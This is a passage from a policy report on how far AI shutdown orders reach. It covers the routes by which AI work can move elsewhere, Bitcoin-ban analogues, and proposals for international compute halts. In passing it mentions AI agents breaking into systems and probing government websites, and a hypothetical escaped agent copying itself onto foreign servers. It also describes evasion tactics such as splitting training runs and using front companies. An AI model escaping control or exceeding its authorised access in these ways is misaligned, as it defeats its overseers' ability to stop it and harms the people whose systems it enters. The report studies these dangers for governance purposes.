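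No published study appears to have measured how an AI shutdown order spreads across companies and countries. The order against Anthropic is the closest real case. Public notices show roughly when AWS, GitHub and Notion withdrew the models, but not how many requests stopped in each country or how many users switched to another model. Researchers would need the providers' traffic figures to find out.

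## How AI work moves out of an order's reach

After a shutdown, a developer still wants to finish its model, customers still want answers, and an attacker still wants to break into hospitals. Any of them may move the work to machines that the order does not cover. This can reduce the order's reach within minutes or over several years, depending on what they need to move and what hardware they can find.

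### The main routes

The times in this table are rough estimates. They assume that the order binds nobody at the destination.

| Route | Time needed | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Another region of the same cloud | Minutes if a copy of the model already runs there, otherwise hours | Spare chips |
| Another cloud provider | Hours with preparation, otherwise days or weeks | Spare chips, money, and the skill to adapt the software |
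| The user's own machines | Hours on existing machines, months to buy more, up to two years to build a very large site | Money, chips and electricity |
| An open-weight substitute | Minutes through a service that already hosts it, days to set it up privately | What the substitute can do |
| Training spread over distant sites | Weeks or months | Network speed and skill |

Moving to another region of the same cloud is usually quickest, because the customer keeps the same account, software and supplier. A model with 100 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes, which a connection of 10 gigabits a second can copy in under three minutes. A shortage of available chips is therefore more likely to delay the move than copying the files. An order that binds the cloud company everywhere prevents this kind of move.

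The best measurements of a move to another provider come from a blockchain, a shared ledger that many independent computers maintain. On 2 November 2022 the German cloud company Hetzner shut down servers that its customers were using to validate transactions on the Solana blockchain, stopping validators that represented almost a fifth of the tokens committed to this work. *Explaining Sustained Blockchain Decentralization with Quasi-Experiments* (Ju, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) reports that Solana took about 49 days to become as decentralised as before.

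That figure measures how widely and evenly the work was spread among validators, so many individual customers may have returned much sooner. Moving was also easy for them, because a validator needs an ordinary server and tokens that its owner can reassign within hours. An attacker who needs one server might move in an afternoon, but an AI developer looking for thousands of scarce chips would probably take longer.

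Work can also move to machines that the user owns. A company with a few AI servers in its office can run a finished model on them the same day if it has the weights. Moving a large training run would take much longer, because the developer would need a new site with its own power supply.

An AI system able to copy itself to other machines would weaken the limits on every one of these routes.

### Whether cloud providers would recognise the customer

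A cloud provider can refuse a banned customer only if it knows who the customer is. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates identity checks at cloud companies as "near-term", meaning they need engineering work but no fundamental research. A single provider can verify a customer's identity, owners and stated purpose without much technical difficulty. Coordination between providers is the weak point, because a customer rejected by one can try another or divide the work among several.

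Dividing the work could also keep each part below the size that triggers a report to the government. Ansari cites a RAND calculation that BLOOM's training could in theory have been hidden as 58 separate jobs of 10^22 operations each. BLOOM is an open-weight model from 2022. Providers would have to share information to notice this, which raises privacy and commercial secrecy problems. A 2023 US executive order called for identity checks on foreign customers of US cloud companies, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

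Providers can also monitor what their machines are doing. Researchers have built software that recognises AI training from signs such as power use and network traffic, with 95 per cent accuracy across ten types of model. But that figure comes from cooperative customers, and nobody has systematically tested the software on customers who disguise their work. It also becomes less accurate when a customer spreads training across several providers. Cloud companies could therefore probably enforce an order against a business that uses its own name, but they would be much less reliable against someone using a front company.

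### Open-weight substitutes

Users can replace the forbidden model with an open-weight one instead of moving it. In 2026 the best open-weight models still trail the best closed ones, and their developers have far less compute. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

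The computation used in the largest training runs grows about fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI figures in Import AI (2026), a newsletter by the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. At that rate, a developer with a tenth of the compute is about 17 months behind (log 10 ÷ log 5 = 1.43 years). The lag in ability is probably shorter, because developers can copy published methods and train on the answers of stronger models. The estimate is also rough because total spending is an imperfect guide to the size of any one training run.

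In an emergency, whether a substitute model can do the specific harmful task matters more than the average lag. Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese company that publishes its models' weights, could also write the exploit code in Amazon's June report, so there was no lag for that task. An order would do more against a model with a dangerous ability that no open-weight model had yet matched, but its effect would fade as open-weight models caught up.

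Barnett and colleagues see no technical obstacle to restricting the release of dangerous open-weight models, so the difficulty is mainly political. They are less optimistic about designing models to run only on particular hardware. This would make leaked weights much harder to use, but no one has yet built a working prototype.

### Training across distant sites

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes a large company training one model across several of its own data centres from a community training one together over the internet. Large companies already do the former. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* argues that a developer could coordinate smaller sites in different grid regions, each near a power plant with a few hundred megawatts to spare. If those sites were in several countries, closing one would slow the run without ending it,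 though a government would still have a single company to which it could direct an order.

Community training is harder to stop but still much smaller. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, March 2026) describes a training run that it says was the largest so far over ordinary internet links. The run produced a model with 72 billion parameters from about 1.1 trillion tokens of text, and anybody with suitable hardware could join or leave while it was under way.

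The main obstacle was network speed. In conventional training, the chips exchange their results after every step. In this run, each participant trained alone for 30 steps and then sent a summary of how its copy of the model had changed. The summary included only the 64 largest changes in each block of 4,096, each rounded to two bits. This made it more than 146 times smaller, cutting it from 288 gigabytes to about 2. At 100 megabits a second, uploading it takes less than three minutes instead of more than six hours, though participants also had to download one another's changes.

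The finished model scored 67.1 per cent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Meta's similarly sized LLaMA-2-70B, which was trained on nearly twice as much text, scored 65.6 per cent but did better on several other tests. LLaMA-2 dates from 2023, so a model that roughly matches it in 2026 shows that the method works but is years behind the frontier. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, the training run took about 4.8 × 10^23 operations, or a twentieth of the 10^25 limit in the Sanders and Casar bills.

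Home computers could not take part in that project, because each participant needed at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, a server that costs several hundred thousand dollars. *Agora* (2026) describes another run, in which most of the 330 contributors used consumer chips. Together they trained a model with 8.6 billion parameters in 40 days, using roughly 2.6 × 10^22 operations. Each contributor held only one part of the model, so none of them ever had all the weights.

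Both the Import AI figures and Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* put the growth of decentralised training at about twentyfold a year. At the start of 2026, the largest decentralised runs were about 1,000 times smaller than frontier runs. If decentralised and frontier training both kept growing at their current rates, the gap would shrink fourfold a year and close in about five years. Epoch AI considers frontier-scale training over the internet technically feasible, but thinks decentralised developers are unlikely to gather enough compute this decade.

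A training run without a central data centre can still have points of control. Participants in the Covenant run exchanged their updates through storage at Cloudflare, an American company, and a validator chose which updates to use. An order to Cloudflare might have interrupted the run, at least until the participants arranged storage elsewhere. A network designed to withstand an order would have fewer such weak points.

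### The first hours and the following months

In the first hours, displaced work can use only chips that are already installed, powered and connected. In the three-country example, spare capacity was enough to absorb country B's work but not A's. A cloud company can also make room for a well-paying customer by turning others away, so a small job can still run even when the market has no spare chips.

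Over the following months, companies can install more chips. Suppose an order permanently closes a share *s* of the world's AI compute, and compute everywhere else grows tenfold every two years, the rate in a 2025 forecast for the whole world that Barnett and colleagues cite. The number of months before the rest of the world has as much as the whole world had at the start is

24 × log₁₀(1 / (1 − *s*))

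The formula gives just under four months for a country with 30 per cent of the world's compute, and about 14 months for the United States, which has perhaps 75 per cent. The American figure is probably much too low, because US companies design most of the chips and Washington could block their export. The formula also leaves out the time needed to build suitable sites, but Epoch AI's *AI data centers* finds that companies are taking the largest ones from empty land to operation in under two years.

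### China's ban on Bitcoin mining

The closest natural experiment is China's crackdown on Bitcoin mining, a different kind of computing. Bitcoin miners run specialised computers that compete to add entries to the currency's ledger, and the winners receive bitcoins. The network's total computing power is its *hashrate*, which miners measure in exahashes (billions of billions of guesses) per second. China was the largest mining country when it announced the crackdown in May 2021, and local authorities enforced it over the next few months.

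China's lead in bitcoin mining was already shrinking before the ban. Rauchs (2021), in *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus*, gives figures from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, where he worked. China's share of the hashrate fell from 75.5 per cent in September 2019 to 46 per cent in April 2021, while Kazakhstan's rose almost sixfold. So some of the later growth abroad would have happened without the ban.

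The world's Bitcoin hashrate fell to a low of 57 exahashes per second on 27 June 2021, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022). By 21 December it was back to 194, almost its level before China's ban, and in February 2022 it reached a record 248. Daily figures exaggerate these swings because analysts infer the hashrate from how often miners succeed, which is partly luck. Ju and colleagues put the fall from the May peak at 51 per cent, close to China's share of the total in April.

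This table shows where the computing power went. The first three columns use the Cambridge data. The last uses figures from the mining company Luxor's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (Philpot, 2026). Luxor's figures may not be strictly comparable with Cambridge's.

| Country | April 2021 | August 2021 | January 2022 | Mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 46% | 0% reported | 21% | 12% |
| United States | 17% | 35% | 38% | 37% |
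| Kazakhstan | 8% | 18% | 13% | 2% |
| Russia | 7% | 11% | 5% | 17% |

Absolute figures are better evidence of displacement than these shares. If China's machines had vanished and no others had moved, the American share would still have risen from 17 to 31 per cent, because the total would have shrunk. American computing power grew by about 2 exahashes per second each month in the first half of 2021, but by about 8 a month between June and August.

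Miners had a strong incentive to move. *The Unintended Carbon Consequences of Bitcoin Mining Bans* (Ibañez, Ladda and colleagues, 2024) explains that the network pays out about the same number of bitcoins however much computing power miners supply. If half the machines disappear, each remaining machine earns about twice as much once the network adjusts the difficulty of its puzzles. The idle Chinese machines were therefore worth more abroad than they had been before the ban. Miners could ship the machines they already had, so a shortage of new equipment did not have to slow the recovery.

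Many miners were also used to moving, because every year they had taken their machines from Xinjiang to Sichuan for the rainy season's cheap hydroelectricity. Sichuan's share of Chinese mining rose from 15 to 61 per cent during the 2020 rainy season. After the ban, trucks full of processors crossed into Kazakhstan, as *The Geopolitics behind the Cryptocurrency Mining in Kazakhstan* (2023) describes, and owners in China sold others to dealers there.

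Many miners never left China. Data from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance showed no Chinese mining in July and August 2021, then 30 exahashes per second in September, or 22 per cent of the world total. Miners could hardly have built that much hidden capacity in a month. The centre thinks it more likely that many carried on in secret and at first disguised their location with foreign internet connections. Some used off-grid electricity and spread their machines over small sites.

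Part of the apparent rise in other countries that August was therefore probably disguised Chinese mining. The data put 3 per cent of world mining in Germany, where the centre knew of no meaningful activity. The data also cover only mining pools with 32 to 38 per cent of the total hashrate, so the country shares are approximate.

China is a capable state that controls its electricity grid, yet it had not eliminated Bitcoin mining five years after banning it. Hashrate Index's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2025) put China's share of the world's hashrate at 14.1 per cent in late 2025. By mid-2026, enforcement in Xinjiang had helped reduce this to 12.2 per cent, or about 115 exahashes per second. That is almost four times the computing power reported from China in September 2021, though newer machines need much less electricity for the same work.

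### Kazakhstan's internet shutdown

Kazakhstan provides better evidence about the first days of a stoppage. On 5 January 2022, during protests over energy prices, the authorities cut off the country's internet access. According to the Internet Society's *Kazakhstan cuts off internet access*, the outage lasted until 10 January, with partial access for a few hours on some days. Bitcoin miners there could no longer reach the network reliably, even if their machines had power.

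bne IntelliNews' *Internet blackouts amid Kazakhstan crisis ‘knock 13.4% off Bitcoin hashrate’* (2022) reported a fall in the world total from about 205 to 177 exahashes per second. A Reuters report carried in Inquirer's *Bitcoin network power drops as Kazakhstan shutdown hits crypto miners* (2022) gave a similar fall of about 14 per cent at major mining pools between late Tuesday and midday on Thursday.

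These losses are close to Kazakhstan's 13 per cent share that month, which suggests that miners elsewhere did not fill the gap straight away. They had few idle machines to switch on, because a mining machine earns money only while it is running. The comparison is rough because short-term hashrate figures are noisy and the monthly share includes the days of the outage, but it fits the view that a shortage of spare capacity limits how much work can move at first. By February the network had more than recovered, mainly because Kazakhstan was back online and the industry was growing.

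Displaced work may also have to move again. By late 2021, mining was using electricity equal to about 8 per cent of Kazakhstan's generating capacity, with up to two-thirds of that going to unregistered miners. After repeated power cuts, the government raised taxes on mining and began closing unregistered sites. Kazakhstan's share of mining fell from 18 per cent in August 2021 to under 2 per cent in 2026. An AI developer that moved to a small country to escape an order could also become unwelcome once it strained the local grid.

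### How AI differs from mining

Large-scale AI work should generally be harder to move than mining. Mining machines work almost independently of each other and need very little data, so an owner can run one in any shed with cheap power. The small hidden sites that survived China's ban would be little use for a frontier training run, which needs thousands of closely linked chips, though many could run a finished model.

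Chinese officials also mostly let miners keep their equipment, which they could sell abroad or take with them. A government that sealed an AI data centre could keep the chips inside. Export controls might stop the owner from replacing them, though evidence of smuggling shows that some chips get past such controls.

AI work also differs from Bitcoin mining when a model's weights are closed. Any miner can download the Bitcoin software and carry on elsewhere, but if a developer withdraws a closed model, its customers can only switch to a different one.

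AI work can move much faster in other respects. Miners had to truck their machines, whereas a developer can send a model to chips abroad in minutes. Ju and colleagues found that a blockchain's decentralisation recovers faster when participants can easily redeploy the resources they need. After China's ban, the Ethereum network, which then relied on general-purpose GPUs, fared better than Bitcoin, whose machines can do only one job. Most AI work also runs on GPUs, and many customers already rent them by the hour.

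Governments would also find it harder to notice that AI work had moved than that Bitcoin mining had. Anybody can estimate Bitcoin's total computing power from its public ledger, but AI has no equivalent record. Officials might see a data centre shut down and have no way to tell whether its work had restarted elsewhere.

### Whether a national shutdown is futile

The British government objected to a power over data centres because blocking models in Britain would not stop them elsewhere. China's ban on Bitcoin mining seems to support this view, since mining worldwide recovered within about seven months.

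A ban may even make the problem worse. Ibañez and colleagues estimate that banning cryptocurrency mining in a country with clean electricity can raise global carbon emissions, because the machines may move to places that burn more coal. An AI shutdown could similarly drive a developer from a country with experienced inspectors to one with none.

The Bitcoin network still lost work in the seven months before it recovered. If its hashrate fell steadily by 51 per cent and then rose steadily back to its old level, it averaged about 25 per cent below that level, so the network did nearly two months' less work than it would have done at its earlier rate. This hardly mattered to Bitcoin, which processes payments at about the same pace whatever its hashrate, but sparing hospitals two months of an AI-run attack would matter a great deal.

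The value of a delay depends on what people do with it. In June, American officials reportedly wanted a few weeks to strengthen the government's defences, and Anthropic used the interruption to train a new classifier. Barnett and colleagues outline a longer version, in which governments first respond to an acute emergency and then set up worldwide monitoring of compute. They warn that the necessary technology has to exist before the emergency, so an unprepared government might waste the time it gained.

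The claim that "the work continues abroad" can also mean two things. The stopped activity may restart in another country, which reduces the order's reach. Or other developers may continue their own projects, which is no objection to the order if the emergency concerns one particular system. The table applies the futility argument to different emergencies.

| Emergency | Force of the futility argument | What a national order can achieve |
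|---|---|---|
| An attack run from machines in the country | Weak | Stops the attack until the attacker finds other machines |
| A runaway system whose copies are all in the country | Very weak | May end the emergency |
| A dangerous training run at one large site | Weak at first, stronger later | Delays the run by months, or longer if chips are scarce |
| A closed model served from many countries | Strong if the order only closes buildings | Much more if the order binds the developer |
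| Misuse of an open-weight model | Strong | Stops local machines only |
| Dangerous progress by developers in several countries | Strong | Slows domestic developers while others continue |

A single attack is the easiest case for a national order. An attacker who loses a rented cluster may find another within a day, but the victims can use that day to change passwords and disconnect damaged systems. Officials can also preserve evidence from the first cluster that helps them find the second. Repeated local shutdowns might wear down a human attacker, though none is permanent.

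Open-weight models are the hardest for a shutdown order to reach. Closing one country's data centres could still interrupt a large operation that needs many servers at once, but it would do little to stop a user running a model on one machine in another country.

How long a shutdown order can delay a dangerous AI model depends largely on how far ahead its developer is. If nobody else could train a comparable model for two years, closing the site could delay such a model for most of that time. The delay would be three months at most if a foreign rival is three months behind, and the order would put that rival in the lead. The government would then have good reason to seek an agreement that the other country will stop too.

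## Shutdowns agreed between states

Governments might want a joint shutdown because an AI agent is out of control on machines in several countries and no government can stop it alone. They would then need to act within hours. They might also fear a kind of AI that nobody has built yet, and each be willing to hold back from building it only if the others do too. That would require a halt to training that could last years. Most published proposals are about the long halt and cover the quick stop in much less detail.

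### What a joint power has to settle

Suppose an AI agent that escaped from an American laboratory has copied itself to rented servers in China, and the US government wants the Chinese government to switch them off. The two governments would save time if they had already agreed who may make such a request, what evidence must come with it and how soon the other must act. They would also need a way to confirm that the servers are off and a rule for turning them back on.

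Evidence is probably the hardest of these to settle. The company that built the agent has the best records, but they contain commercial secrets, and intelligence agencies rarely want to reveal how they learned something. Even with all its own logs, OpenAI needed eight days to trace the July break-in to its agents. In June Anthropic complained that the US government had given it only verbal evidence. Beijing would have even less reason to trust an unsupported claim from Washington.

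Governments could avoid some of this argument by choosing a measurable trigger. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that would block any training run above a set number of operations. The paper rejects tests of dangerous abilities as the main trigger because they miss dangers that nobody has thought of. A count of operations is more objective, but it would not help with the escaped agent, because its training is already over.

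States can use satellites and electricity records to check that a data centre has shut down, but not that its operator has deleted one model and kept other programs running. Barnett and colleagues see no technical hurdle to regular inspections of data centres, so the main question is whether a government would let foreign inspectors in.

The rule for resuming work also affects whether governments will agree to a shutdown. If both governments must consent to a restart, either can keep the other's systems off indefinitely, perhaps while its own companies catch up. If either can restart alone, the shutdown lasts only until the less worried government decides to resume.

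### Speed and unanimity

Requiring every government's consent prevents rash shutdowns but makes urgent ones unlikely. Suppose five states share the power. Each has an 80 per cent chance of approving a shutdown within a day in a real emergency, and a 5 per cent chance of approving one in a false alarm. If they decide independently, the chance of a shutdown in either case depends heavily on how many states must approve it.

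| Votes needed | Chance of a shutdown within a day in a real emergency | Chance of a shutdown in a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 33% | Almost zero |
| Any three | 94% | 0.1% |
| Any one | Over 99.9% | 23% |

Outvoting a government does not switch off the machines on its territory, which limits majority voting even if it looks like the best compromise. If the dangerous system is in China and China votes no, the other four votes achieve little. The governments' decisions would not be independent either, because all five would probably rely on the same company's evidence, and a mistake in it could mislead them all. Reducing the number of governments that have to agree is a more dependable way to gain speed. With only two, the chance that both approve in time is 64 per cent.

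A treaty could also let one state trigger a short shutdown that lapses unless the others confirm it. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a comparable rule for surprise inspections. Any member can demand one on another member's territory, and it goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's executive council vote against it within 12 hours. But no member demanded one in the convention's first 25 years. Demanding an inspection means openly accusing another state, which is a serious diplomatic step and embarrassing if the inspectors find nothing. A government might be just as reluctant to demand an AI shutdown, even if the treaty allowed it to act alone.

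### An international body with a compute cap

Andrea Miotti of Control AI wrote an early plan for Britain's AI Safety Summit in 2023. *Taking control* (Miotti, 2025) proposes a Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at nearly all intellectual work. Governments would ban training above 10^24 operations everywhere except inside the consortium, where scientists from member countries would study how to control very capable systems. Above a second, lower threshold, developers would need a regulator's approval.

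MAGIC would also maintain a "kill switch", Miotti's term for an emergency system rather than a device. Officials would watch for danger, raise an alarm and then halt the training run or withdraw the model. They would hold regular drills to time this process. The drills are the part of the plan that would help most with a quick shutdown, because they would reveal problems such as a missing phone number or an uncooperative cloud company before a real emergency.

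The plan would have depended mainly on the United States, home to most of the leading developers, and China, their closest rival. A cap on only one of the two countries would have given the other the lead. The cap would also have become harder to introduce with each year of delay. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model from 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, four times Miotti's limit.

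### The Compute Pause Button

Al Ramiah and colleagues describe eleven mechanisms along the supply chain that governments could use to control compute before anyone uses it for a dangerous training run. Inspectors would track the specialised machines and materials that chip factories need, such as extreme ultraviolet lithography systems, which print the finest circuits. Factories would report how many AI chips they made and stay within quotas like those the US Drug Enforcement Administration sets for controlled drugs. Each chip would have an identifier and a record of its owners. Cloud companies would verify large customers, data centres would limit how many chips could work together in a cluster, and chips would have some controls built in.

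Each mechanism needs a rule, a way to enforce it and a way to check compliance. Al Ramiah and colleagues compare this to income tax, where a law sets the rate, employers withhold the money and auditors look for fraud. They admit that developers could still evade a limit by splitting up a large training run. They also doubt that limits on clusters will work for long, because Google DeepMind has cut the network capacity needed for distributed training by about 99%.

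This plan depends most on the states that make chips or chip-making equipment. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that the United States, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan help set the technical standards. The Netherlands is equally hard to replace, because the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines. China makes few advanced chips, so the other states could restrict supply without its cooperation. But they could not shut down the chips China already has, so a pause that covered those chips would need China's consent.

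The report draws on four precedents:

| Precedent | What it achieved | Limit as a model for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, with 191 states | Inspectors exposed undeclared nuclear facilities in Iran | North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and built weapons |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, with 193 states | Verified destruction of virtually all declared stockpiles | Weak against powerful or uncooperative states |
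| Operation Warp Speed, the US Covid-19 vaccine programme | Vaccines within about a year | One country, where nearly everyone wanted the same result |
| Wassenaar Arrangement on exports of arms and sensitive technology, with 42 states | Shared control lists that members write into their own laws | No inspectors, and China is outside it |

The two treaties show that rival states can accept inspections of dangerous technology, but none of the four precedents shows that states can stop an activity in several countries within hours. A nuclear inspection can lead to months of argument before anyone imposes a penalty. That delay is tolerable for a weapons programme that takes years, but too long for a large training run, which can finish in about a month.

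Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that their plan works only if political will appears, the technical safeguards mature in time, states cooperate and the public demands action. They leave these conditions unresolved. Because the conditions account for most of the difficulties, the report is more useful as a list of what governments would need to build than as evidence that they could build it.

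### The MIRI draft agreement

The most detailed recent draft agreement comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that wants governments to halt work towards *superintelligence*, AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The two countries would be the first members of an executive council, which could later admit other states with special influence over AI. Scher and colleagues keep the council small so that it can change the rules quickly.

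Scher and colleagues consider the United States and China indispensable to an agreement because most frontier AI development takes place there. If the United States paused alone, they estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, developers in a third country would probably catch up within a couple of years. The agreement therefore has to become global, but Scher and colleagues expect the two countries to bring in nearly all others through security guarantees, access to AI infrastructure and, if necessary, sanctions.

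The draft would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. Smaller runs would be unrestricted. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. This hardware limit is fairly consistent with the training thresholds. If each chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second, 16 of them would reach the lower threshold in 18 days but would need about five years to reach the upper one.

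Training methods are improving, however, and Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in just over four years a run of 10^22 operations would produce what takes 10^24 today, and nobody would be monitoring it. They therefore also want to ban research that leads towards superintelligence. They believe only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for it, so interviews and whistleblowers could help expose secret work. The research ban is the most intrusive part of the draft, and Scher and colleagues say they are "not excited" about it.

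The halt could last decades. Before lifting it, governments might require years of demonstrated success at making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, strong controls on misuse, and a single AI project under worldwide monitoring. Scher and colleagues leave the exact conditions open.

The draft would do little in a sudden emergency. It focuses on training and lets people keep using existing models, since controls on inference would be more invasive. If an existing model escaped, the inspectors' records of where the chips are would help officials find it, but they would still need a separate power to stop it.

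Barnett and colleagues, also at MIRI, describe a simpler option in which states stop making new AI chips. Advanced chips are made in a few dozen large, fragile factories, so rivals could confirm that a factory had closed from satellite images and electricity use. The agreement would need Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. The moratorium would slow the growth of compute but would not switch off existing machines.

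### Why each state might wait for the other

A state that pauses alone bears the losses from pausing and may fall behind its rival. A state that does not pause benefits if the danger turns out not to be real, but shares the harm if it is. These incentives can prevent an agreement that both states would prefer, as a small example with invented numbers shows.

A state loses 1 point by pausing. If only one state pauses, the other gains a lead worth 3 points and the one that paused loses 3. If the danger is real, each state loses 20 points unless both have paused. Both governments put the chance that it is real at 10 per cent, so the expected harm to each state is 2 points. The table shows the expected results.

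| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | A: −1, B: −1 | A: −6, B: +1 |
| **A continues** | A: +1, B: −6 | A: −2, B: −2 |

Each state gets a better result by continuing, whatever the other does, so both continue and end up with −2 instead of the −1 they would get if both paused. Continuing alone gives B an expected gain of 1 point, but it is a large gamble, since B gains 3 if the danger is false and loses 17 if it is real.

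If both governments instead put the chance at 30 per cent, the expected harm rises to 6 points. A state that continues while the other pauses then expects −3, which is worse than the −1 it would get by pausing too. Each would therefore keep its promise if it trusted the other. With these numbers, this is true whenever both put the chance above 20 per cent. But a state that pauses alone would expect −10, so each would still want proof that the other was pausing.

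Even at 10 per cent, imperfect inspections can preserve the agreement if the other state responds to cheating. If inspectors detect cheating early enough to prevent a lead, and the other state then resumes work, cheating does not pay when the chance of being caught is above two-thirds. Sanctions worth 3 points lower that threshold to one-third.

Neither remedy works if the governments disagree too much about the danger. If B puts the chance at 3 per cent, its expected harm is 0.6 points, which is less than it would lose by pausing. B would then rather have both states continue, even with better inspections. Scher and colleagues accept that neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough in 2025 to agree to a halt. They suggest starting with less demanding steps, such as sharing information, which would give each side some evidence of the other's good faith before it risked much.

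States should find it much easier to agree on quickly stopping runaway AI agents than on a general halt. A runaway agent's home country gains nothing by letting it run, and the other country where it is running wants it off its machines. The main drawbacks of cooperating are embarrassment and the exposure of secrets.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China have agreed to warn each other about AI incidents, but neither has promised to shut anything down. After President Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Washington in September 2026, both governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements. They are nearly identical, except that the American text uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence",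 where the Chinese text uses "AI".

Both governments have work to do at home before the channel can carry a useful warning. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other. Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an autonomous agent breaking into websites in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The July break-in would have fit Triolo's description but perhaps not Chan's.

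On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he also expected the US and China to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

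Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for coordination against AI risks, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI at the same summit, according to EconoTimes (*Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). This would limit how armed forces use AI but would not require anyone to shut a system down.

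BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) describes a broader agreement in Shenzhen, but neither Bessent's remarks nor the Chinese account confirms it. The governments do not appear to have announced a separate session of the dialogue that month. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the two presidents expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

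A warning from one country could help extend a shutdown to another, even if the second country had no duty to act. If the United States told China which Chinese servers an escaped agent was using, Chinese officials could shut them down under existing cybersecurity and emergency laws. They would probably want to if they believed the warning and did not suspect a trick to expose or disable a Chinese company.

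### Industry commitments

AI companies have also promised to slow down or accept more supervision. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for independent evaluators inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of development, and cooperation between countries. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic committed on its own to letting evaluators in, and that Sam Altman pledged OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators could spot a dangerous system earlier, but letting them in does not oblige a company to stop when they find one.

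Companies have stopped work voluntarily. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI paused training of its latest models in September, after its agents probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume when it was confident in its additional safeguards, so the company decides when the pause ends.

Competition makes such promises fragile, as it does for states. In his 2023 plan, Miotti criticised company safety policies that allowed a developer to break its own rules if it thought a competitor was being reckless. Anthropic moved further in that direction in February 2026, when, according to Semafor, it dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate and would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. A government order that applied to every developer would remove this excuse, at least within one country.

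### Cheating, rival blocs and domination by the strongest

The most common objection to a joint halt is that someone will cheat. Scher and colleagues reply that frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which intelligence agencies can trace through purchases, electricity use and informers. This is reasonable for new chips, but existing chips are a serious problem. The world has about 17 million H100-equivalents. If 1 per cent of them went uncounted and worked together efficiently, they could complete a forbidden run of 10^24 operations in about four hours. Scher and colleagues want inspectors to find existing chips as well as track new ones, because they recognise that the absolute number of hidden chips matters more than their share of the total.

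A treaty might also divide the world into blocs, with states outside it hosting developers who want to continue. Scher and colleagues would deny those states chips and chip-making equipment, then apply sanctions, and finally use other means to "disrupt, slow, or impede" a dangerous project. The supply controls could work well against a small country that imports all its chips, but would be much weaker against a large state with its own chip factories. Sabotaging such a state's data centres could start a war. Some strategists would rely on the threat of sabotage instead of a treaty. Barnett and colleagues describe one such plan, *Superintelligence Strategy*, in which rival states use that threat to deter each other from building destabilising AI.

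The strongest state could also use a safety agreement to hold back its competitors. China has some reason to suspect the United States of this. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and Beijing objected. A Chinese official might fear that an American request for an emergency stop was another trade measure. Inspectors from both countries, published reasons and short time limits would make abuse harder, though a powerful state could still ignore these safeguards.

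Scher and colleagues respond to a related worry, that monitoring chips and researchers would help authoritarian governments. They argue that an unrestricted race is worse because it could leave perhaps one to ten people in control of a superintelligence. This is a serious argument, but it does little to reassure countries outside the executive council. Britain lost access to Anthropic's models in June without a say in the decision, and a council of two could do the same to every other country at once. Those countries would want a vote, but the United States and China could reply that each additional veto would slow an urgent shutdown.

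## Design choices that change an order's reach

Legislators who write an emergency shutdown power decide who must obey an order, what it can stop, when officials may issue one and how it ends. Choices that widen an order's reach usually also increase the damage if officials issue one mistakenly or dishonestly.

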